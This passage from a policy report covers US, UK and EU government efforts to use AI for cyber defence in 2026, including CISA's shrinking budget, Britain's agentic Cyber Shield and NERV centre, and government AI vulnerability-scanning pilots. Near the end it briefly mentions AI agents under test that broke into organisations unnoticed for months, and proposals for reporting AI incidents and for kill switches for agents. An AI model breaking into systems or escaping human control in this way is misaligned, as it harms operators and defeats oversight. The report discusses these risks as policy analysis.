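Allied governments have no publicly confirmed right to early access under the framework. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

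Britain has had early access to at least one model through its developer. Anthropic says AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June launch. AISI also tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and later tested both Astra models with their safeguards off. Such tests help British officials warn about what attackers may soon be able to do, but they don't give a British hospital access to a model. Officials can also lose their access suddenly. The June directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no publicly known exception for allied officials.

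Allies benefit when American companies fix their products, since a patch for Microsoft's software works in Britain too. They gain much less for systems that only they use. An American partner with a month's head start has little reason to use it to look for flaws in a patient-records program sold only to British hospitals.

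## Who pays for the US effort, and who does the work?

Federal agencies pay for most of the US effort from their existing budgets. Neither the AI Action Plan nor Executive Order 14409 provided new money. States, companies and nonprofits have taken on some of the work that CISA used to do or pay for. CISA has lost almost 30% of its staff since the start of 2025. It still has duties under the order, but the White House has given most of the leading roles to other bodies.

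### No new money in either document

The White House designed the AI Action Plan to work with existing funding. According to its text in the Federal Register, Executive Order 14409 applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", which is a standard clause. In April 2026, two months before the order, the administration asked Congress for a large cut to CISA, which is a stronger sign of its funding priorities.

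The order includes one attempt to find money. It gave the White House budget office until 2 July to determine, with the National Cyber Director and CISA, whether any federal grant programs had spare funds for "applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection." The office does not appear to have published its answer, and there is no public sign of a resulting grant. Any grants would have funded finding flaws, which AI already does well, so a water company seeking money to hire someone to install patches would not have qualified.

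The order also gave the government's personnel office until 1 August to expand the cybersecurity side of the Tech Force, a program that recruits technology workers for temporary federal jobs. The order set no recruitment target and did not specify which agencies should get the recruits. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand people had already left CISA, including many of its experts in areas such as AI security.

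The administration has not announced extra money for CERT/CC either, although Moussouris thinks the center cannot afford enough analysts for Gold Eagle. The 2027 budget request would cut $15.2 million from the part of CISA that handles vulnerability management, threat hunting and training, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### CISA's budget and staff

The table gives CISA's funding by fiscal year (October to September). Funded posts are jobs the budget pays for, which usually outnumber the people employed.

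| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Congress | Posts or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | About $2.9 billion | About 3,300 staff by the end of the calendar year |
| 2025 | – | About $2.9 billion | 3,732 funded posts |
| 2026 | About $2.4 billion and 2,649 posts | About $2.6 billion | 2,341 staff in February 2026 |
| 2027 | About $2.5 billion and 2,865 posts | Not settled; the House bill has $2.4 billion | – |

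In 2026, Congress cut CISA by about half as much as the administration wanted. The administration's request would have cut nearly $500 million and more than 1,000 posts, Federal News Network (2025) reported. A House panel approved a cut of $134 million, according to MeriTalk. The later compromise cut $268 million and set aside $20 million for hiring, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*, a summary of the bill. The version that became law in April dropped the money for immigration enforcement, but CISA's share probably did not change much. In June, House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026) described the 2027 House bill as cutting CISA by more than $250 million, which implies a 2026 budget of about $2.65 billion.

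News reports put the cut requested for 2027 at anywhere from $360 million to $707 million. The larger figure is roughly the total for the programs that would shrink or close. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) explains that transfers within the agency and other adjustments reduce it to about $360 million. CyberScoop (2026) suggested that the figures may also differ because the budget documents started from different baselines, as Congress had not yet passed the 2026 bill. The table's figure of $2.5 billion assumes that the smaller cut is measured from the 2025 level.

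CISA's staff fell from about 3,300 people to 2,341, a drop of 29% that Axios rounded to a third. The budget request for 2027 would cut 867 posts from the 3,732 funded in 2025, leaving 2,865. That is about 500 more than the number of people CISA employed in February, so the request would leave room to hire, although not necessarily for the jobs that people had left. CISA told its employees in the spring that it planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles.

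Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* includes $31 million for such hiring and moves $100 million from earlier appropriations to sustain CISA's core work. In September, the House passed a stopgap that gave Congress more time to agree (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own homeland security bill on 12 November.

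### The 2026 shutdown

CISA spent part of 2026 with even fewer people at work. According to the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy, funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed on 14 February in a dispute over immigration enforcement and resumed on 30 April. During a shutdown, only the staff an agency needs to protect life and property can keep working, and the agency cannot pay them until the shutdown ends.

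Three days before the shutdown began, CISA's acting director told Congress that 888 of the agency's 2,341 employees would keep working, and warned that the reduced staffing would impede its work with state and local governments (Gottumukkala, 2026). The services that continued included CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026).

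If CISA kept to that plan, it had about a quarter as many people working as at the start of 2025. The timing was poor, because the shutdown was still under way in April, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on AISI's cyber range. A federal agency could still look up which flaws to patch first, but a water company that wanted CISA to test its defenses would probably have had to wait.

### What small operators would lose in 2027

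Many of the posts in the 2027 request have little to do with cyber defense. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 301 were already vacant, 223 belonged to a chemical plant inspection program whose legal authority had lapsed, and 63 dealt with bombing prevention and school safety. The request would also add about 200 posts, including 53 coordinators to work with the states, and give $66 million more to a program that protects federal networks.

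The cuts to direct help matter more for a small hospital or water company. CISA's regional offices would lose $42 million and 71 of the field advisers who help utilities and local governments improve their defenses. CISA would cut $45 million from training for outside partners and point them to free courses elsewhere. It would also stop developing a program of shared security services for critical infrastructure. Spending on CyberSentry, which places intrusion sensors on some operators' networks, would fall by 75%. CISA said better technology would make the program cheaper to run.

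The request would also cut $19.3 million from the team that tests operators' defenses through penetration tests, in which security experts try to break into an organization's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. CISA estimated that it might do 240 fewer of these tests, a reduction of about 60%. That suggests it now does about 400 a year and would save roughly $80,000 for each one it drops.

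AI could make this work much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a GPT-6.2 Astra run through the Zero Energy network cost a median of $168. A real test would cost more, because someone has to agree on its limits with the water company, make sure the model doesn't shut down a pump, and explain the results to a manager who may not be an expert. Even at $5,000 a test, $19.3 million would pay for nearly 4,000 tests. Such a program would be a direct way to use AI for defense, but the administration has not announced one.

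### States and towns on their own

The Multi-State ISAC, which shares warnings among state and local governments, lost its federal support in 2025. CISA had funded the nonprofit that runs it, the Center for Internet Security, through a cooperative agreement. CISA ended that agreement and said it would instead help states through grants, free tools and direct assistance. StateScoop quotes a spokesperson who warned that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers.

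The new approach could work if the grants and assistance were large enough, but the 2027 request would cut the field advisers and tests that provide much of the assistance, and the grants are small. In 2025, DHS offered $91.7 million to states and territories and $12.1 million to tribal governments, according to Gottumukkala. Congress had set aside $1 billion over four years for the state and local program in 2021, so the 2025 round was well below the average of $250 million a year. Divided evenly among the country's roughly 39,000 county, city and town governments, the $91.7 million would be less than $2,400 each.

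Local governments have few people to take over the work. In a 2024 survey reported by StateScoop, 80% of local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees, and 35% met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 46% of state governments. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security said a city or county office may have just one technology or security employee, who has little time to formalize its security practices.

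The center's pilot with OpenAI, announced in September 2026, is a small attempt to help those staff do more. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which matter most, and help fix them. The pilot covers more of the process than the grants in the order would, because it includes repair.

The pilot could show whether AI helps one overworked employee install more patches or only gives that person a longer to-do list. To find out, the partners would have to compare how long towns took to fix serious flaws before and during the pilot. They have not announced how many governments will take part or what the pilot will cost. OpenAI gains potential customers, and a town that came to rely on the tools might later have to pay for them.

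Large companies can pay for their own arrangements. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, reported that some operators were losing faith in the government's willingness and ability to help them. Such an alliance may protect small operators indirectly, for example by keeping the power on, but it does not replace the field adviser who used to visit the water company.

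### The AI Cyber Challenge

The clearest case of US government spending on AI for cyber defense is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which began before the AI Action Plan. DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with help from ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. It offered $29.5 million in prizes, about 1% of CISA's annual budget.

Teams built systems that had to find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, seven systems searched real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. A team scored points for finding a flaw and more for writing a patch that removed it without breaking the program. Speed also counted, as did accuracy, so a team could not win by submitting thousands of guesses.

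DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group led by Georgia Tech, won $4 million. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, won $3 million and $1.5 million respectively.

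These results are old by late-2026 standards, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. But the contest rewarded teams for fixing flaws, while the order's grant review covered only detection. A patch helps a defender much more than it helps an attacker. If the document-preview program in the hospital's server had been part of the contest, its two volunteers could have received a fix along with the report.

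DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and offered another $1.4 million to help get the technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on. Trail of Bits released a version of its system that runs on a laptop. But the tools work on source code, so they suit software makers and volunteers better than hospitals, which usually have no access to the code of the programs they run.

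President Trump canceled the Energy Department pilot, which would have followed the contest, by about February 2026, and brought AI closer to operators. No later US plan has funded a similar program.

### Who is in charge?

No single agency runs the US effort. The table shows how the order and later announcements divide the main jobs.

| Job | Lead | CISA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury Department | Consulted on its creation; helps run it |
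| Deciding which models are covered frontier models | Director of the NSA | Consulted |
| Designing the early-access framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Joint lead |
| Directives to civilian agencies, and help for small operators | CISA | Lead |
| Finding grant money for AI vulnerability detection | White House budget office | Coordinates, with the National Cyber Director |
| Dealing with operators and AI companies on AI security | Super Intelligence Force | None announced |

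The National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, has a role in most of these jobs but no large agency to carry them out. The director's office led the early calls with technology companies about Mythos. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined those calls but had little influence on the process, a source told Axios.

The Super Intelligence Force is the White House AI task force that discussed attack reporting in November. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and named it after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump wrote that it will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups, in a post quoted in *White House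 AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The group adopted its charter later in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

That job overlaps heavily with CISA's. CISA already supports eight of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors directly, and its field advisers and state coordinators know the people running local utilities. The task force's two leaders come from an office that coordinates spy agencies and a regulator that investigates companies, so an operator that has just been hacked might hesitate to tell either of them. The task force's members seem to know about this problem, since they discussed operators' legal fears in November (also covered in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026).

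CISA may be helping in private, though Geller noted the public silence about it. To warn thousands of water companies about a new kind of attack, the task force will need to use CISA's contacts or build its own.

CISA also did not receive Mythos, one of the strongest models, when other agencies first did. In June, the White House was still considering whether CISA should use it to scan federal networks for unknown flaws (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). The order had just told CISA to help rural hospitals get such models where appropriate, even though the agency's own access was not yet settled.

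### Was it right to shrink CISA?

The administration argues that a smaller CISA can focus on its core mission of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. According to SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million*, the White House budget office said the cuts would end "weaponization and waste" and accused the agency of having been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". The censorship charge refers to CISA's work with technology companies against online misinformation around the 2020 election. A source familiar with the president's thinking told Axios that he associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who called that election the most secure ever.

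Some of this case is reasonable. A program without legal authority doesn't need 223 posts, and some experts doubted that CISA was protecting infrastructure well even when it was larger. But the election security program had only 14 people, so closing it explains very little of the fall in staff. The proposed cuts to field advisers and penetration tests would also reduce protection of critical infrastructure, which the administration says is CISA's core mission.

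Andersen insists that CISA can do what the order requires. "You'll see us all over that executive order," he told a conference in June, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He said the agency would help AI developers secure their models, use AI to defend networks, and advise businesses and states on managing AI. CISA issued its patching directive eight days after the order, which supports his claim. But helping thousands of small operators takes many more people than issuing a directive, which requires a few experts and legal authority.

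Critics think CISA has lost too much. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank critical of the administration, says the agency is "in tatters" and nearly all its senior career officials have been forced out. CISA had no Senate-confirmed director as of June, and as of May it had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told Axios that CISA would normally explain to the White House how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but now lacked "the bench strength". Many of the critics are former officials who may be attached to the agency they built, but the staff numbers support their criticism.

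If CISA hired the 300 people it plans to and nobody else left, it would have about 2,640 staff, still a fifth fewer than at the start of 2025.

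## What is the United Kingdom building, and with what money?

Britain is building a National Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to detect and respond to attacks. It also plans a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which would search critical infrastructure and the wider economy for weaknesses. In October 2026 the government announced £60 million for the Shield and £70 million for NERV. Most of the Shield is still being designed, and the results so far come from much cheaper work, in which government teams used AI models to search their own systems. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* reports that by early December these searches had found more than 1,300 flaws in 18 departments.

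Earlier British steps mostly concerned the security of AI. The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in late 2024 and published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. The Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 focused instead on the public sector's own computers, and the first AI pilot was part of that work.

### How the Shield would work

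NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a page in the agency's annual review, describes the Shield as a program to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". An agentic system works through many steps with little human direction.

Suppose an intruder gets into a British hospital's document server at three in the morning. An AI agent might detect the intrusion because the server has started sending patient files to an address it has never contacted. The agent would then analyze how the intruder got in and which other machines they had reached. It might respond by cutting the server off from the wards' computers and blocking the address, hours before the hospital's security staff arrived for work.

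The NCSC wants two kinds of agent, modeled on how human security teams divide their work. Red agents would probe the hospital's systems for weaknesses, and blue agents would defend them. Both would share what they learned, so lessons from a break-in at one hospital could help protect others. The table lists the six functions the NCSC thinks the Shield needs, as Muncaster (2026) reported in July in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The hospital examples are illustrations.

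| Function | What it could mean for a hospital |
|---|---|
| Reliable, explainable AI for live systems | The IT manager can see the reason for each change an agent makes |
| Agents that work together securely across organizations | The hospital's agents join a national operation, but the hospital keeps control of them |
| Automatic discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities | An agent finds a flaw in the document server and switches off the faulty feature |
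| Real-time information sharing | Agents at other hospitals start looking for the same intruder |
| Automated scanning of important British internet addresses | The NCSC learns that the server is open to the internet |
| Automated national mitigation | Networks across the country block the intruder's web address |

The scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC acknowledged that some of the functions need significant research progress, and in October it added a chapter on AI to its book of open research problems. According to the law firm summary *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* (Conventus Law), agents would first identify vulnerabilities and threats, and automated repair would come later.

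### How far the agents may act alone

The government has not published a rule on this. The NCSC says the agents would work under the authority of the organizations that own the systems, within limits set by owners, government bodies or regulators (Computer Weekly, *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*). But it also wants agents that can "run national-level operations on behalf of the country" (The Stack, *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*).

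Those two aims could conflict, and it is unclear who would decide if they did. During a fast-moving attack, the NCSC might want every hospital to disconnect a certain product within the hour, while surgeons at one hospital were relying on it. If owners really are in control, the hospital can refuse, leaving itself and perhaps others exposed. Otherwise, someone in London could switch off a system in use in an operating theater.

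Some actions are much riskier than others. If an agent blocks a harmless website, someone can unblock it in minutes, but if it changes the settings on a medical records system, nurses may lose access to drug charts until someone finds the cause. It would be reasonable to let agents block known malicious sites without approval and require them to ask before they act on any clinical system, but the October funding announcement did not settle this. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, noted that the Treasury had not said how far the tools would act without human oversight, or when anyone would deploy them.

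### Who is building it, and by when

The Shield is a joint project of the NCSC and the science and technology department. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, outlined the idea in April 2026, arguing that standard commercial security products would not be enough to protect critical infrastructure. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the Cabinet Office then approached AI companies for help. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, confirmed the plan in a lecture in May, and in July the NCSC published a list of the Shield's functions with an open invitation to AI developers, infrastructure operators, security companies and academics.

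The invitation was necessary because neither the NCSC nor the government can develop and operate the Shield alone, as the NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote. The NCSC plans to test tools first with defenders in government and critical sectors, then move to products that companies can sell more widely. That order favors organizations with enough staff to host a trial. A small operator would probably get the Shield later, as a product it has to buy.

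In May, officials hoped to have the system running within five years, according to The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026). It was then meant to "detect and flag" threats to critical infrastructure, airlines, telecoms firms and other major companies, a less ambitious goal than fixing flaws automatically. In its July plan, the NCSC promised to "test, iterate, scale" but set no dates.

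The whole Shield is forecast to be running by May 2031, five years from May 2026. In November, the NCSC warned that AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure would come within two years. If both forecasts are right, those attacks could begin about two and a half years before the Shield is complete. Some parts should arrive sooner, particularly the scanning, but the automated response would matter most once an attack had started.

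### Finding weaknesses and stopping attacks

NERV has a narrower purpose than the Shield. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), NERV will use AI tools to identify vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the economy. The government has published little else about it, and little about how it would relate to the Shield, whose plans also include national scanning.

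The word "exposure" in NERV's name suggests a focus on where weaknesses are. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, deals with flaws in products, such as the hospital's document software. NERV could find out which British organizations run the faulty version on a machine reachable from the internet, and warn them. A warning about its own server would help a hospital decide what to do first much more than a list of several hundred new flaws would.

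Finding weaknesses is in some ways easier than responding to attacks. The hospital has days or weeks to act on a warning about an exposed server, but perhaps only minutes to stop an intruder who is copying files. A false alarm from a scan wastes an analyst's afternoon, while one in an automated response could take a working server offline. Responding also covers attacks that no scan would predict, such as a criminal logging in with a nurse's stolen password. In that case the software may have no flaw, and only the criminal's unusual behavior reveals the intrusion.

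From outside, a national scanner can detect machines that face the internet but little of what lies behind them. To scan further, NERV would normally need the hospital's permission, since British law makes unauthorized access to a computer an offense. NERV would also accumulate a list of the country's weakest systems, which would be valuable to foreign spies. Gold Eagle's store of unpatched flaws creates the same problem.

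### The money

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced the funding on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. The table includes the biosecurity program for comparison.

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Agentic AI for cyber defense, including a £25 million challenge fund |
| NERV Centre | £70 million | AI tools to find vulnerabilities |
| AISI | £120 million on top of its existing funding | Tests of AI systems, research and technical standards |
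| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detection of biological threats, and medical countermeasures |

The Treasury did not say how many years the three sums related to cyber defense cover, although it did for some other items, such as the £23 million over three years that Stan lists for an institute studying AI and the economy. If the £130 million for the Shield and NERV also covers three years, it comes to about £43 million a year. Over the five years that officials hoped the Shield would take, it would be £26 million a year. It is also unclear whether the Budget itself confirmed each sum.

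Either way, the amounts are modest by British standards. The Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers only the public sector, came with more than £210 million. The 2022 national cyber strategy came with £2.6 billion over three years for cybersecurity and for replacing outdated government technology. The government does not publish the NCSC's budget separately, so the agency may be spending more than the £60 million on the Shield. Even so, Britain has announced new money for AI-enabled defense, and neither the US AI Action Plan nor Executive Order 14409 provided any.

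The Shield's challenge fund, worth about £25 million, will support British AI and cybersecurity innovators, leaving £35 million for the rest of the Shield. The fund is roughly the size of the prize money in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which rewarded teams for patching flaws as well as finding them. The Treasury has not said whether the British fund will reward both.

Part of the Shield's money will also pay for "scoping" a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can test products under adjusted rules. Scoping is only the planning stage, so the trial itself is some way off. The sandbox could be one of the more useful parts of the package, because it could settle who is responsible when an agent takes down a hospital's server by mistake. Until that is settled, a cautious hospital manager would probably leave the agents switched off.

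The £120 million for AISI is nearly as much as the Shield and NERV receive combined, but only part of it will go to cybersecurity, because AISI also studies other dangers from AI. Its tests of AI models' hacking ability do not directly protect hospitals, but its staff have worked on defense, including in the first government pilot.

The October package also includes a training center in Manchester, which the NCSC will run for government cyber and AI specialists. It addresses a shortage of these specialists, who are needed to check the AI tools' findings.

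### What the pilots found

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, ran the first pilot as weekly hackathons over a month. Teams from nine government organizations used frontier AI models to search code that departments had already published. British departments normally make their source code public, which lets attackers read it but also let the teams share it with AI companies without much extra review.

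The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab* by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3). That is about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. GC3 did not publish the staff time, which probably cost more than the tokens. If five people from each organization each worked four days, for example, that would be 180 working days.

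GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each codebase through a chain of six AI stages, each of which challenged the one before. In one case the chain downgraded a finding because a backup mechanism was in place. Another team ran ordinary scanning programs first, then had a model investigate the results and look for small weaknesses that an attacker could combine. A third wrote five reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so that different people would search hundreds of services in the same way. GC3 did not list all the models the teams used.

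GC3 described one critical flaw in a key government digital service. The service stored its code on GitHub, a website for software development, and used an automated process to handle proposed changes. The process normally restricted what strangers could do, but anyone could start it by posting a specially written comment, and the system would run any commands the comment contained. An attacker might have stolen the passwords and access keys that the process used, then approved their own changes to the service's code.

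AI was good at finding this kind of flaw, in which several harmless-looking steps add up to a serious weakness. GC3 said the models traced vulnerabilities from one service to another, which traditional scanners cannot do. In June the NCSC's director of operations, Paul Chichester, said AI models were finding flaws in government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*).

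#### False alarms and human effort

GC3 did not publish a false-alarm rate. A person on the team with the six-stage chain checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives. GC3 concluded that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, and that a badly planned search wastes money and overloads the security team.

AISI staff spent two weeks searching their own research platform for security flaws, using three methods. Pointing an AI coding tool at the source code took the least preparation and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But many of those flaws were less serious than the tool's reports indicated, or impossible to exploit, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that this method took the most human time overall.

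AISI got clearer results when it let an agent try to break into a test copy of the platform, or had a security researcher direct the model step by step. One model found a five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens. The agent had to prove that the attack worked, so the engineers had less to argue about. A small hospital could afford the £150 but might not have anyone who could set up the test safely and understand the result.

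In the same exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other people's credentials. A hospital with only basic alerts might therefore miss an AI intruder, which is a good argument for the Shield's detection work.

#### What the totals mean

On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that two pilots had helped to "identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities" in government systems. The word "potential" matters because GC3 said that some of its 407 findings were already known and covered by other protections. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, but GC3 did not claim that they had fixed all 407. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of them.

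The government has published much less about the second pilot. If the total of 1,000 includes the 407, about 600 of the potential vulnerabilities came from work without a comparable public account. Stan reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the BBC later in October that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in certain public bodies. These figures and the newer total of 1,300 may count different things, so they are a poor guide to how quickly the program is improving.

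Public code was also a convenient place to start. It had been checked extensively before publication, so it may contain fewer flaws than the old private systems many departments still run. GC3 plans a second phase with more departments, more models and private code. Searching private systems could reveal more flaws, but departments will have to consider more carefully what they send to an AI company.

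The pilots did little to speed up repairs. Their findings joined the departments' ordinary queue for patches, and GC3 wrote that "Finding isn't the same as fixing." By contrast, Narayan said the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The organizations in Verizon's study took 43 days on average, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of flaw. A similar reduction in repair time at hospitals and water companies would probably help them more than another thousand findings.

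Narayan, Jarvis and the cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, will lead the wider use of frontier AI on government systems. Narayan also promised a National Cyber Action Plan "soon", which is separate from January's Government Cyber Action Plan.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The pilots and the Shield depend on cooperation, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose duties. The government introduced it in November 2025, and it was still before Parliament in October 2026. As introduced, the bill would extend the UK's existing security rules for essential services to data centers and to larger companies that manage other organizations' IT. Covered organizations would have to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. For the most serious violations, regulators could impose fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover,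 whichever is higher.

A hospital that pays an outside company to run its computers might benefit a lot from the bill. The hospital now depends on whatever security its contract requires. The bill would put a legal duty on the company, which is better placed to install patches and could do so for all its customers at once.

In October the government proposed to also look at AI in the bill. The Cabinet Office said it would explore how organizations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to protect essential services from AI systems that escape human control. Narayan also wanted to ensure that somebody could properly review serious incidents. The government has not yet settled the details, which it said it would work out with members of Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

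These changes mostly concern AI systems that go wrong. They would matter if an AI agent under test broke into a British hospital, as models have done to other organizations, but they would not give the hospital an AI tool or require anyone to build one. The NCSC and AISI are separately working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, because these could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

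Carla Baker, a UK policy director at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Muncaster that the effect of the reporting rules would depend on which organizations they covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". Baker also said that companies have taken months to notice some break-ins by AI agents. A 24-hour deadline does little good if it starts only when the company discovers what its agent did, so Baker wants companies to monitor agents while they run. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity software, asked the government to consider kill switches for agents.

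### Doubts about old systems

Most of the security experts Computer Weekly quoted welcomed the Shield but doubted that Britain's organizations were ready for it. An engineering director at the security company Illumio said many still struggle with old infrastructure and slow patching, so their defenses will not really operate at machine speed. The director also worried about whether public bodies and infrastructure operators could afford AI at this scale. The £60 million is a small sum if it has to pay for agents at every hospital.

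Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on a large-scale scanner's findings or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". The question applies even more to NERV, because its published purpose is to find vulnerabilities. The pilots had government teams ready to receive the results, but thousands of companies and local services would not have such teams.

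Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security company CybaVerse, argued that most organizations get hacked through weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems, and that an AI agent often would not flag these. His account of how organizations get hacked is plausible, and it supports spending on basic security. His claim about AI agents is less convincing, because in AISI's search for configuration errors, AI models found serious ones that its own engineers had missed. A red agent could also try weak passwords, as a human attacker would, though it could not make a hospital pay for better monitoring.

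These critics work for companies that sell security products, but the NCSC has similar doubts. Haigh wrote that the Shield "faces significant delivery challenges".

### Whose models?

The models most useful for the Shield are American, although the NCSC calls it a "sovereign" capability. If agents in British hospitals had relied on Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, the US export controls would have stopped those agents for 19 days, and no British official would have had a say.

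AISI has already had trouble getting access to frontier models. Narayan announced in October that it had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. The Cabinet Office said that the new tests followed work with AI developers and the US government. The extra £120 million will pay for more researchers and better tests, but it cannot guarantee the researchers access to the newest models.

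Ministers accept that this is a problem. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said when the Treasury announced the package in October. The package adds £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies and pays for work on chip design. Britain also has a £1.1 billion plan for AI sovereignty. Experts saw it as a turn toward practical questions of national control, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. Still, sums of this size seem unlikely to produce a rival to the strongest American models soon. The Treasury's announcement also welcomed up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for Britain's new biosecurity lab.

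The pilots suggest a cheaper way to reduce the risk. GC3 found that the design of the search mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. Every model AISI tried in its exercise found something worth fixing. Neither exercise showed that the same holds for detecting and stopping attacks, but if it does, the NCSC could build the Shield so that its agents can switch to another model when one becomes unavailable. The replacement might be an older model, or an open-weight one running on British computers, which no foreign government could turn off.

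## What are the EU, Japan, Australia and Canada doing?

The EU has done the most to impose legal requirements on companies. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices sold in Europe have had 24 hours to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. The European Commission also published a plan for AI and cybersecurity in July, but most of its nine actions were not yet due in early December. Japan has launched a program to stop major attacks before they do damage, and in November it announced a $63 million emergency package that includes an AI-powered testing team. Australia and Canada have national cyber strategies that predate the AI models of 2026. In June, both joined the United States, Britain and New Zealand in a public warning about those models, and the allies' joint work has so far consisted mostly of advice.

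### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and most devices that connect to a network. It is a general product law, but AI has made it more urgent by shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is first used in an attack. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced.

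*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines for reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting. A product's maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a patch or other fix becoming available. The maker must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security, with a final report due a month after the 72-hour notification.

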